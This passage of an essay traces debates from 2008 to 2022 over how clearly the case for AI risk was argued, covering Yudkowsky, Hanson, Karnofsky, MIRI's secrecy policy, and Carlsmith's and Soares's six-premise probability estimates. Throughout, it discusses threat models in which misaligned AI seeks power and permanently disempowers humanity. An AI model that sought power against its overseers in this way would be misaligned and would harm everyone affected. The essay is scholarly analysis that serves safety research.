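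This is a stricter demand than asking for a legible argument. Like the rule that kept the Big Push out of economics, it can exclude a perfectly clear idea. Yudkowsky asked which ideas, tested before humans existed, would have let an observer foresee human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some observers might well have had too little evidence to do a decent job. So someone who follows Hanson's rule may have little to say about an event that doesn't resemble earlier ones.

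Yudkowsky's main objection was that past data usually fit more than one abstraction. Moore's Law describes the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. A forecaster can treat that growth as a function of time, of investment in factories and research, or of the amount of thinking that researchers do. All three fit the record, but they give very different forecasts in the case under dispute, where the researchers are themselves programs that run faster on each new chip.

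Yudkowsky then asked whether Hanson's own work met the standard. Hanson's paper on economic growth with machine intelligence used a simple growth model, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it didn't allow for minds that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it became "unvetted", and whether Hanson could state his criterion. Hanson replied that economists normally start with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many researchers don't achieve what the original group would in a hundred times as many years. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed differently. Hanson explained his choice of model, but he didn't give a rule that a stranger could use to tell a vetted abstraction from an unvetted one. He was relying on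 an economist's trained sense of what counts as a small departure from a standard model. He may have been right to, but his demand was supposed to replace that sort of judgement.

Hanson maintained the demand in a later post, *Vet Abstractions*. He called the failure to vet abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk, and warned people against trusting an idea because they are proud of understanding it.

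Near the end of the debate Hanson asked what Yudkowsky knew that others didn't, and "why can't he tell us?" Yudkowsky had already given part of an answer in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, where he wrote that when two people who both take disagreement seriously still disagree, it would be surprising if the cause were intuitions that are easy to put into words. Later he listed likelier causes, including unusual technical knowledge, intuitions that are hard to verbalise, patterns recognised from experience, emotional commitment to a conclusion, fear of having been wrong, and self-deception. All of these could feel much the same to the person who has them. The day after Hanson's question, Yudkowsky wrote that he had exhausted himself on a walk trying to work out the reasons for his views on how far AI depends on large insights, and that he couldn't see how Hanson could have done that work for him.

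He also doubted that meeting such demands changes anyone's mind. He suspected that people reject strange ideas at once because they resemble science fiction or a cult, and look for a reason afterwards. His example was Eric Drexler, who had proposed building machines at the molecular scale. People told Drexler to supply technical details or get a PhD, and he spent six years doing both. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, the people who had asked for this didn't change their minds. Hanson replied that a person's estimate can rest on many factors, so there need not be one true objection. Yudkowsky's evidence was also thin, and the explanation was convenient for him because people kept rejecting his ideas.

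### The effect of the audience

Yudkowsky looked back on the debate in 2021, in a published written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. AI had advanced quickly since then, mainly because developers trained neural networks with far more computing power, not because AI systems rewrote themselves. Yudkowsky said he had concentrated on his most powerful argument against Hanson's objections and missed a more boring way in which those objections could fail. His "ur-failure", he said, was letting himself be influenced by an audience that was nodding along to Hanson. He had thought about how Hanson might be right and how to persuade the audience, when he should have considered how reality might differ from his own beliefs in either direction. He said he might have thought about the right subject if his opponent had expected faster progress than Yudkowsky did.

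Yudkowsky's account is direct testimony that arguing in public distorted a forecast about AI. He says that he spent his attention on one critic's objections and looked for his own mistakes mostly on that critic's side. This isn't quite the distortion Nguyen describes, since Yudkowsky doesn't say that he dropped a reason because outsiders couldn't follow it. It could also happen in a private debate, although he blamed the audience. The account is one man's explanation of his own error, 13 years later. He admitted that the development would have been harder to foresee in 2008 than in 2018, and nothing shows that he would have foreseen it without an audience.

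The same conversation contains some evidence for the other side. Ngo said the old argument had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would happen first and make self-improvement much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had since learned to state such things explicitly, which was partly why he asked for so many careful wording changes in Ngo's summaries of his views. If he had written the premise down in 2008, readers could have questioned it then.

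### A charity evaluator asks for a clearer case

Holden Karnofsky had a practical reason to want the case in writing. He had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him to evaluate the Singularity Institute. He explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

The Institute had plenty of written material. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that until recently anyone who wanted the basics had to read either an academic chapter by Yudkowsky or a series of blog posts more than a million words long. Karnofsky had read most of the posts and enjoyed them, but he found the Institute's arguments too vague to rebut. He could think of many possible replies to his objections, but he couldn't tell which of them the Institute would defend, even after discussing the objections at length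 with its supporters.

Karnofsky first objected that an AI designed to have goals in harmony with human values would still be extremely dangerous, since the designers' theory might be wrong and they would have no chance to test it. He also objected that the Institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. He thought it could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Finally, he thought the Institute's scenario was unlikely because it needed many specific things to happen, including a sudden jump to general intelligence.

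Karnofsky didn't hold all of his own views to the standard he set. In his first objection, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the design, and said he had no tight argument for this. He did offer some support by quoting a comment that supposedly proven security in cryptography often turns out to rest on an error. The unequal treatment seems fair enough, because the Institute was asking for money based on its views and he was explaining why he wouldn't recommend giving it.

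He also counted the lack of impressive endorsements against the Institute. He thought that, with so much at stake, a well-argued case should have won over more people with relevant achievements. He offered to read up to 50,000 words of replies if the Institute formally authorised them, and said that new achievements or endorsements could also change his mind.

Muehlhauser largely agreed with Karnofsky. He said that the complaints were either correct, or mistaken but unanswered "in clear argumentative writing", and that he was working on both problems. He had already written a plain-language introduction. A list of the Institute's research problems had taken him 16 hours, and several bibliographies and reference pages had taken 10 to 25 hours each. The Institute had also hired a philosopher, Rachael Briggs, to explain its main theoretical result in terms other researchers would understand.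 So some of the missing material was missing because nobody had spent a few days writing it, not because it depended on tacit knowledge. But a bibliography is much easier to write than a convincing answer to the tool objection. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both published replies to Karnofsky within a few months.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

By 2016, Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that had grown out of GiveWell, and he considered AI risk an outstanding cause to fund. He summarised how he came to this view in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and gave the details in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The Institute's replies play little part in either account.

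He cared most about why so few people with relevant expertise shared the Institute's concern. In 2012 he had assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish, and his best guess was that they had something like the tool objection in mind. He was therefore giving a lot of weight to an unwritten argument that he had never heard and whose existence he had inferred from the experts' silence.

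He first came to doubt that the argument existed through conversations. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed it, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. In early 2014 his team spoke to a few AI researchers, and by June he guessed that the field had neglected the problem rather than set it aside for good reasons.

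The biggest change came after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out. He thought its message was very similar to the Institute's, though stated more clearly and carefully, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it won a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values with people's was a problem. Karnofsky didn't find the criticisms he saw compelling, and none of the AI researchers he saw respond used the tool objection.

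So the book changed his mind even though little in it was new to him. It put the argument in front of people he thought could refute it, and they didn't. This benefit of legible arguments is easy to overlook because it went to a reader who already knew the argument and was watching how others responded. The clearer writing and Bostrom's academic standing may both have mattered, and we can't separate their effects using Karnofsky's account.

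Some of this evidence reached Karnofsky through conversation. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. In early 2015, AI researchers and others met at a conference in Puerto Rico and afterwards published an open letter. Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But the reports he heard from the conference, together with everything else he knew, convinced him that his guess about hidden counterarguments had been wrong. Researchers are unlikely to publish that they have never thought about a problem, or that they avoid it because it sounds silly, but they might well tell a friend.

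Conversation also changed Karnofsky's view of the people involved. Many supporters of the Institute had told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. By 2012 he had noted that its leading figures publicly rejected this reasoning. Yet in 2016 he listed their rejection of it among the things he had learned by getting to know people better, and he linked to a conversation about existential risk with the Institute. He, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had held such a conversation in January 2014, and a transcript is public. He apparently needed to hear people reason at length before he was confident that they meant what they had written.

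None of this made him more favourable to tacit knowledge in general. He had once believed that people with a record of practical success had subtle intuitions they couldn't easily formalise, and he had tried to become more like them. He had suspected that he and the early members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good, gave too much weight to arguments "that could be expressed in a particular kind of language", which is very close to the critics' complaint about legibility. By 2016 he had moved away from this view. He thought successful people were often too busy to think carefully about AI risk, or had habits of thought suited to other problems, and that no such habits could make up for not having thought about it. He had also become more interested in simple, logical arguments with surprising conclusions and no clear flaws, though he still wanted to investigate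 them thoroughly before acting.

His history only partly fits Yudkowsky's suspicion about stated objections. The Institute's written replies in 2012 didn't win him over, but the reactions of respected outsiders did. He had said openly that year that endorsements would count, though, so he wasn't hiding his real objection behind a demand for better writing. He also reported that he had understood the basic logic all along, and that new observations had changed his mind more than the discovery of any fallacy had. He described his reasons as difficult to summarise and far from conclusive.

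### A funder doubts public discussion

In 2017 Karnofsky explained in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* why he had become less enthusiastic about debating in public. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had been publishing their reasoning in detail for nearly a decade. He could hardly think of a case, especially in recent years, where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed their views. The valuable criticism they received came from a fairly small number of well-informed people who followed their work closely and usually knew the staff in some other way.

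This is useful evidence from an organisation that had tried harder than most, but it covers only one benefit of publishing, which is feedback from strangers. It leaves out any mistakes that staff caught while preparing a document for publication, as well as readers who used the reasoning to decide whether to trust a recommendation and had no particular reason to write in. The well-informed critics had also presumably learned partly from what the organisations published.

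Karnofsky later described the problem of having too little in print. He told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, in an interview that Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions about money and talent based on a hypothesis about how important the present period might be. He thought so few people saw the world this way that it was holding the work back, and that it would help to have something people could read, "which there hasn't been".

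### Stating what kind of support a claim has

Muehlhauser had by then moved from the Institute to Open Philanthropy. In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), he set out a writing standard. Authors should say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. They should also open with a summary that links to the relevant sections, and indicate which considerations matter most to their conclusions.

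The standard doesn't require a citation or a full argument for every claim. An author may say that a claim rests on a careful review of studies, a general intuition about how the world works, an expert's opinion, or a vague impression from reading and unrecorded conversations. An author may even say that it came from a source they remember trusting but can no longer identify. Where authors can share more, Muehlhauser encourages them to provide quotations, data and summaries of their conversations.

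This removes much of the pressure to invent a justification after the fact. A researcher who expects a safety method to fail because several engineers seemed uneasy about it can write that. In the earlier example, the reader learns that the researcher has reasons beyond the written 2:1 argument, and roughly what they are, but not whether they add another 2:1 or nothing.

The standard also depends on authors knowing what persuaded them. The subjects in Polanyi's shock experiment didn't, and would have sincerely reported the wrong syllables. Even an author who does know may seem less convincing for being candid, because a page full of "my impression is" can look weaker than a confident page by someone with no better evidence. This matters less with readers who expect the labels and know how to use them.

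### A review that nobody else could read

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and the outside academics it consulted were mostly unimpressed by the MIRI research they reviewed. It explained its reservations at length and published the academics' reviews anonymously, so readers could assess the criticisms without knowing who had made them.

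In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant, $3.75 million over three years. One of the main reasons was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding by the machine-learning community. It did not release the reviewer's name or the reasoning in the review.

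The grant page does fairly well by Muehlhauser's standard. In it, Open Philanthropy discloses that an expert's opinion influenced the decision, describes the expert, and explains how far the opinion changed its view. The opinion was also used to support a modest claim. Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it now had a stronger case that the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. That can be enough for a funder willing to back long shots.

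But a reader here has no argument to assess in place of the reviewer's authority, and can't check that authority either, so has to rely on Open Philanthropy's judgement of an unnamed person. It would help to know how many people Open Philanthropy had asked. Suppose that each qualified reviewer has a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about work that is actually of little value. If a funder consults only one reviewer, an enthusiastic review is fairly strong evidence. If it consults ten independently, the chance that at least one is enthusiastic about such work is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, so one enthusiastic review is much weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy did say that it had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited. This suggests that readers should discount the review somewhat, but doesn't show by how much.

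There may have been good reasons for the secrecy. Reviewers often speak more freely when they know that nobody will quote them, and a prominent researcher might not want to take a public side on MIRI. The mathematics of logical induction was also public, so anyone with the training could check the proofs, but they couldn't check the reviewer's reasons for thinking that the work might make advanced AI safer.

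## 2018 to 2021: Withheld research and the effort to write out the case for AI risk

About a year after that grant, MIRI decided to keep most of its research private. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Over the next three years, by contrast, other researchers tried to set out the whole case for AI risk step by step, so that readers could see what it depended on.

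### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote that its main goal was "deconfusion", which he described as becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of adding 8 to infinity, which neither he at ten nor the best mathematicians of 1700 could make sense of. By twenty he could, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought people's ideas about how to aim a powerful AI at a chosen task were still confused in the same way.

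Explaining such ideas takes time, and MIRI was in a hurry. Soares also doubted that outsiders would get much from them. The physicist Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations, but Maxwell found them by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes inside a private institute, Maxwell would have had to join it to read them. Soares did admit that the policy had a real drawback, since it would make it harder to work with outsiders studying the same problems.

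MIRI also worried that its ideas might help people build more capable AI. Some mathematics carries little risk of this kind. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks the rounding error in a calculation but doesn't make the calculation faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares didn't think MIRI could tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble, so he favoured delay.

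Soares also thought the prospect of publishing changed how people think. MIRI's researchers, including him, flinched away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet worked through. At retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, they said they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely. He wrote that it was hard to appreciate how much attention goes into imagining other people's reactions until you spend a long time in a closed room. He wanted his staff to stop trying to make ideas persuasive or easy to defend.

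This is first-hand testimony for the critics' claim that expecting an audience narrows thought. But it comes from people who favoured the policy, and a retreat differs from an ordinary week in other ways, such as having fewer interruptions. Soares also did not separate the worry about how an idea will look from the fear of helping someone build dangerous AI. Only the first counts against legible arguments themselves, since the second would apply to any useful idea, however its author presented it.

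Some of what he wrote supports the defenders of legibility. He said that writing MIRI's paper on logical induction made its authors less confused. He also thought that machine-learning scientists began to take AI risk seriously only after the people warning about it had made their concepts coherent. He wrote that someone with the right intuition in 1998 would still have talked nonsense when pressed, and that serious scientists would have been right to notice.

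MIRI expected that withholding its research would make it harder to attract researchers and donors and to get useful feedback. Soares said he was trying to convey what he believed, not offering an argument that should lead any rational person to the same policy. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the private research had largely failed and that it was looking for other approaches. Outsiders couldn't study the failure in any detail, so another group might spend years on the same idea. Soares had listed duplicated work among the risks of waiting to publish.

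### A forecast with secret reasons

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, attacked a related kind of secrecy in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. "Timelines" are forecasts of when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Taylor described an unnamed organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because they might help people build it sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

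Taylor argued that organisations have an incentive to predict short timelines, because a project that seems close to success attracts more money. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project won more than a billion euros from the European Union but never produced the simulation. She also reported that a well-regarded person in AI safety had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments on timelines, because getting people to think them through might speed up AI. A norm like that discourages people from publishing arguments against a forecast as well as arguments for it.

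Taylor said that most of the people involved weren't consciously lying, and several commenters replied that "scam" was therefore the wrong word. They also said that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about incentives to predict that AGI is far off. Many AI researchers thought talk of imminent AGI damaged the field's reputation, and some of the most famous had said publicly that AGI was far away. Zachary Lipton, a professor whom she had quoted as an example of how the field treats its critics, wrote that he was sceptical of AGI arriving soon and that she had taken him slightly out of context. She apologised and added a note.

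The best reply to her defended secrecy. If a researcher expects AGI soon because two existing techniques would work unusually well together, publishing that reason invites someone to combine them. A commenter who worked at MIRI compared this to physicists openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible. Explaining exactly why the reason is dangerous may also reveal it, so the researcher can't easily prove that there is one.

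Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that forecasters publish their forecast and say how much of it rests on private technical reasons and how much on ordinary evidence, such as the history of earlier technologies. This follows the spirit of reasoning transparency and lets readers see how much they are taking on trust, but it doesn't help them judge whether the private reasons are any good. For that, someone suggested finding a person both sides trusted to look at them.

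Assuming that good private reasons must exist is also dangerous. One commenter recalled that the United States justified the Space Shuttle by claiming it would save money, which plainly made no sense. Soviet planners assumed that the Americans had a secret use for it and built a copy to be ready when they found out what it was. In 2012, Karnofsky had made much the same mistake about the AI experts' silence.

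Taylor had written down some of her own technical reasoning, so a reader could see where it was weak. She gave a 99% chance that training a human-level AI would require more than 10,000 times as many simulated lifetimes as the number of games AlphaZero, a Go-playing program, had needed to learn Go. The reader put the chance nearer 50% and pointed out that her figure was mostly guesswork. Nobody could check the unnamed organisation's reasoning in this way, because it was secret. AI has since advanced much faster than Taylor's essay suggested it would, and a commenter who had sided with her wrote six years later that the enthusiasts had been right about the direction. But this can't show whether the secret reasons were good, since people may have predicted that AI would arrive soon for bad reasons and been lucky.

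### The missing jump

The published case for AI risk also had problems. *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) compared the reasons people gave for working on AI with the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Adamczewski read Bostrom as arguing that the danger comes from failing to align AI, that AI's capabilities will probably jump suddenly, and that catastrophe is therefore likely.

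Adamczewski pointed out that the jump was crucial to the argument's claims that a single AI system could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and that nobody could solve alignment by trial and error. If capabilities grow gradually, other people may have systems nearly as powerful, and developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems.

By 2019, some prominent researchers no longer based their arguments for AI risk on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that humans could lose control of the future to misaligned AI even if progress was gradual. Others had set alignment aside and worried that people would misuse AI, or that AI would make war between great powers more likely. Adamczewski thought people who prioritized AI should make clear which of these arguments actually motivated them.

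In one online discussion, readers disagreed about whether Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depended on a jump. One reader didn't recall that it did, while another thought the book's picture of a single project controlling the world made little sense without a jump. The book is long and careful, but even a clear explanation of every step can leave readers unsure which steps the conclusion needs.

A reader of *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* also felt discouraged from commenting, because earlier readers might already have made the same points in private. Some of the essay's open questions seemed to have obvious answers, and the reader couldn't tell whether nobody had suggested them to the author or he had found them inadequate.

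Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, complained more broadly that the classic arguments had received little careful written scrutiny. In 2020 he explained why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still thought AI safety deserved high priority. He questioned an easily missed assumption in the older stories that developers might create a hugely capable system and only then discover that its goals are wrong.

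Garfinkel's example was a house-cleaning robot whose developers reward it only for reducing dust. In the older kind of story, such a robot might harm people to prevent dust. But a system's goals and abilities usually develop together during training, so the developers would notice that the reward was a mistake long before the robot could take over the world, and probably before it could open a door. For a catastrophe to happen anyway, a training method that seemed promising would have to produce systems that would kill people, and nobody would have to notice the problem until one had been built. Garfinkel doubted both conditions, but a reader who disagrees with him can see which claims to dispute.

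Garfinkel also thought that if researchers had taken so long to notice flaws in the old arguments, they should worry about their ability to judge new ones. Wei Dai, who had long written on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's early blog posts, objected that people there had noticed plenty of flaws, and linked to his own posts. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson, Grace and others had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. He thought a 2018 post by Christiano arguing against a sudden takeoff had changed many minds, but saw no clear reason someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s.

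So the objections had been legible for years without having much effect. Writing an objection down lets others check it, but someone still has to read it and care whether it is right. Garfinkel remembered a strong feeling a few years earlier that the risk was very high and that all existing criticisms were weak. Some people wondered whether there was still time to finish a PhD in machine learning. He felt that something had gone wrong but wasn't sure what. Max Daniel, another researcher in the discussion, mostly didn't share this memory, though he thought there had been some unhealthy deference.

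### Rebuilding the argument

Richard Ngo tried to reconstruct the case for AI risk in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). In his version, people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be agents that pursue large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Older arguments often assumed the second claim by treating an advanced AI as something that maximises a fixed measure of value. Ngo dropped that assumption and asked what might make a trained system pursue goals at all. He listed traits such as planning, self-awareness and concern for large-scale outcomes, which a system can have to varying degrees. He also treated the speed of AI progress as one influence on whether people keep control, along with others such as how well they understand their systems and how well they coordinate.

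Ngo ranked the claims by how confident he was in each, assuming the earlier ones were true, but didn't calculate an overall probability. He was most confident that people would build such AIs. Writing out the argument left him least confident that the AIs would pursue large-scale goals, an assumption that the argument's advocates rarely defended. He worried that his reasoning about goals might rely too heavily on comparisons with people.

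Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, went further and assigned a probability to every step. He worked at Open Philanthropy and considered his analysis closer to Ngo's than to any other. Like Ngo, he avoided relying on AIs that maximise a fixed quantity, and he put less weight on sudden jumps in capability, on AI systems that rewrite themselves, and on a single group coming to dominate the world. He relied instead on the idea that a system able to plan and to understand how power works will often have reason to seek power, whatever its goals are.

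When people change an argument's premises but keep its conclusion, the new premises may be after-the-fact justifications. Carlsmith thought the basic idea had stayed much the same, at least for him and others he knew: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad they might try to disempower people. On this view, the sudden jump was not essential to the argument. That is plausible for Carlsmith, but anyone who had once found the jump crucial should have become less confident in the conclusion after giving it up, unless the replacement was equally convincing. Few people had recorded their confidence in each premise beforehand, so it is hard to check whether their confidence in the conclusion fell as it should have.

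### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith's argument concerns an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. It covers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy, and that also make plans based on an accurate picture of how power works. He estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. Soares later supplied his own figures for the same premises in Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*

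| Premise, assuming all those above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
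| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Multiplying is the right way to combine such figures. If $A_1$ to $A_6$ are the premises, then

$$P(\text{all six}) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,P(A_3 \mid A_1,A_2)\cdots P(A_6 \mid A_1,\ldots,A_5),$$

which for Carlsmith is $0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises.

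Carlsmith explained each number. He gave premise 3 only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone put a system to use. He gave premise 4 a higher probability because if such systems are both tempting to use and hard to make safe, someone will probably use a dangerous one. He gave premise 5 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far less than the disempowerment of all humanity, and the world might respond effectively before things got that bad.

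He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Using low and high estimates for each premise gave a range of about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also tried to allow for two doubts that weren't about any one premise. He had a general sense that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Even the most explicit version of the case therefore included some judgement that he could identify but couldn't set out as an argument.

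### Whether the format lowers the estimate

Soares thought the report clear and well reasoned, but far too optimistic. Using a shorter version with three premises, he put the risk at 77%. Most of his comments were about AI itself, but he also objected to the form of the argument, because a person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of about 50%. The answer for $n$ steps will then be near $1/2^n$, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format.

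Yudkowsky had called this the multiple-stage fallacy. In a well-known example from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. Whatever got him through the first stages also made him likely to get through the rest.

Soares was right that a longer argument can by itself lower the final estimate. If someone's probabilities are consistent, the product is the same however many steps there are, but hedging each step towards 50% can lower it. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true and is split into six equally likely steps, each of which must then have a probability of about 89%. If the estimator moves every step a tenth of the way towards 50%, each becomes 85% and the product falls to 38%. With three steps,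 it falls only to 45%.

But this kind of hedging can't explain much of Carlsmith's result. If he had moved all his figures a tenth of the way towards 50%, the originals would have been about 67%, 83%, 39%, 67%, 39% and 100%, and their product is 5.6%. A larger shift would put the original figure for premise 6 above 100%. The result barely changes because his estimates for premises 3 and 5 are below 50%. Hedging towards 50% would have raised those estimates, and could not have lowered them from, say, 90% to 40%.

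Soares's other point, that people don't adjust later steps enough for the truth of earlier ones, does better. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. In a careless world premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a 70% chance, independently of one another, and in a careful world each has 10%. Each premise then has a 40% chance on average, and someone who multiplies the averages gets 6.4%. The true chance of all three is

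$$\frac{0.7^3 + 0.1^3}{2} = 17.2\%.$$

In this invented model, each premise that comes true is evidence that the world is careless, so the correct figures to multiply for premises 3, 4 and 5 are 40%, 62.5% and about 69%. Carlsmith used 40%, 65% and 40%, so he raised the probability of premise 4 about as much as in the model but did not raise that of premise 5. He may have been right, since disempowering everyone is much harder than doing a trillion dollars of damage. If he had used 69% for premise 5, his total would have been about 9%.

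Carlsmith replied to Soares that he had been thinking about raising his probability for premise 5 for this reason. Soares had found a weak point, and he could challenge it because Carlsmith had given each step its own probability. But the objection would explain only a factor of about two, and their overall estimates differed by a factor of more than ten.

Carlsmith and Soares each also tried a different number of premises. Carlsmith's three-premise version gave $0.65 \times 0.35 \times 0.20$, or about 5% again, but he had deliberately made his versions agree, so this isn't much of a test. Soares's estimate fell from 77% with three premises to 69% with six. He had expected a drop and chose both sets of figures quickly, but even if we take the drop at face value, the format lowered his estimate by only about a tenth.

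Soares thought it was fairer to describe survival as also needing several things to go right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith found this helpful, but answered that the calculation only works if all three are necessary, and people might survive without one of them. He thought some claims do require many things to happen, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. In the discussion of his *Draft Report on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he had also argued that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how much it requires.

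There is no fixed rule for how many steps an argument has. Carlsmith openly said that dividing one in the right places takes "discriminating taste", which is awkward for an exercise meant to make judgement explicit. He also offered Soares an alternative argument with only two steps: AGI arrives by 2070, and Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about the danger if it does. This version leaves the reader to decide how far to defer to MIRI.

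The six premises were more useful for locating the disagreement. Replacing only Carlsmith's figures for premises 3 and 5 with Soares's raises Carlsmith's product from 5% to 27%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how hard it is to build safe systems that people will want to use, and whether the world would recover from early disasters. They could exchange evidence about early disasters. Soares cited the response to the coronavirus, which he thought had taught governments very little about preventing the next pandemic, and Carlsmith cited the reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

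The comparison is only approximate, because Soares used his own idea of which AI systems were worth worrying about "instead of trying to contort my thinking around Joe's". The contortion he avoided is a small example of what critics of legibility fear, which is that an author's categories can shape how everyone else has to think. Other people found Carlsmith's premises easier to adapt. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its own claims to Carlsmith's, and notes that they are closely related but not identical.

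Carlsmith had supported his 5% estimate with dozens of pages of reasons. In May 2022 he added a note saying, in a single sentence, that it had risen to more than 10%. He didn't give new figures for the premises or say what had changed his mind. Shorter timelines alone probably wouldn't explain the increase, since raising premise 1 to 100% brings the original product only to about 8%. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% would bring it to just over 10%, but so would many combinations of smaller changes. In a later essay, Carlsmith described how people who had not been worried about AI often became much more worried after trying an impressive new model. Anyone who expects to react this way should already be more worried. Readers can't tell whether his revision was a reaction of this kind or a correction to the argument.

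## 2021 to 2022: Yudkowsky's published debates and the complaint about authority

Carlsmith had offered Soares an argument that depended almost entirely on whether Yudkowsky and others at MIRI were right about the danger. Readers could judge that only if they knew what Yudkowsky thought and why. In late 2021 MIRI gave them much more information about both by publishing nearly unedited logs of debates between Yudkowsky and other researchers, which Soares had moderated on Discord, an online chat service. Yudkowsky first debated Ngo, who had written his own reconstruction of the case for AI risk and was least confident in its claim that advanced AIs would pursue large-scale goals.

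### Arguments made to order

When the discussion began on 5 September, Ngo had questions to ask, while Yudkowsky was guessing which difficulty Ngo was overlooking. In a preface added before publication, Yudkowsky admitted that this mismatch made some of his answers look evasive. He also asked readers not to report anything in the log as his "main" argument, explaining that people get stuck in different places, so he argues differently with each of them.

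Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, had done this in a draft summary. In emails that he and Yudkowsky later published, Shah agreed to change the wording but asked whether refuting the argument would change Yudkowsky's overall view a lot, or hardly at all because he had several other arguments. A critic who doesn't know the answer can refute the argument without learning whether the conclusion is any weaker.

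Shah did get some useful corrections by sending the summary to both men before publishing it. He had written that people should expect a catastrophe unless they find a way to constrain the goals that an AI's plans aim at. Yudkowsky asked him to write that they should expect one "by default", since the draft ruled out every other kind of solution. Ngo objected to the term "narrow AI", because he also had in mind general systems that only answer questions.

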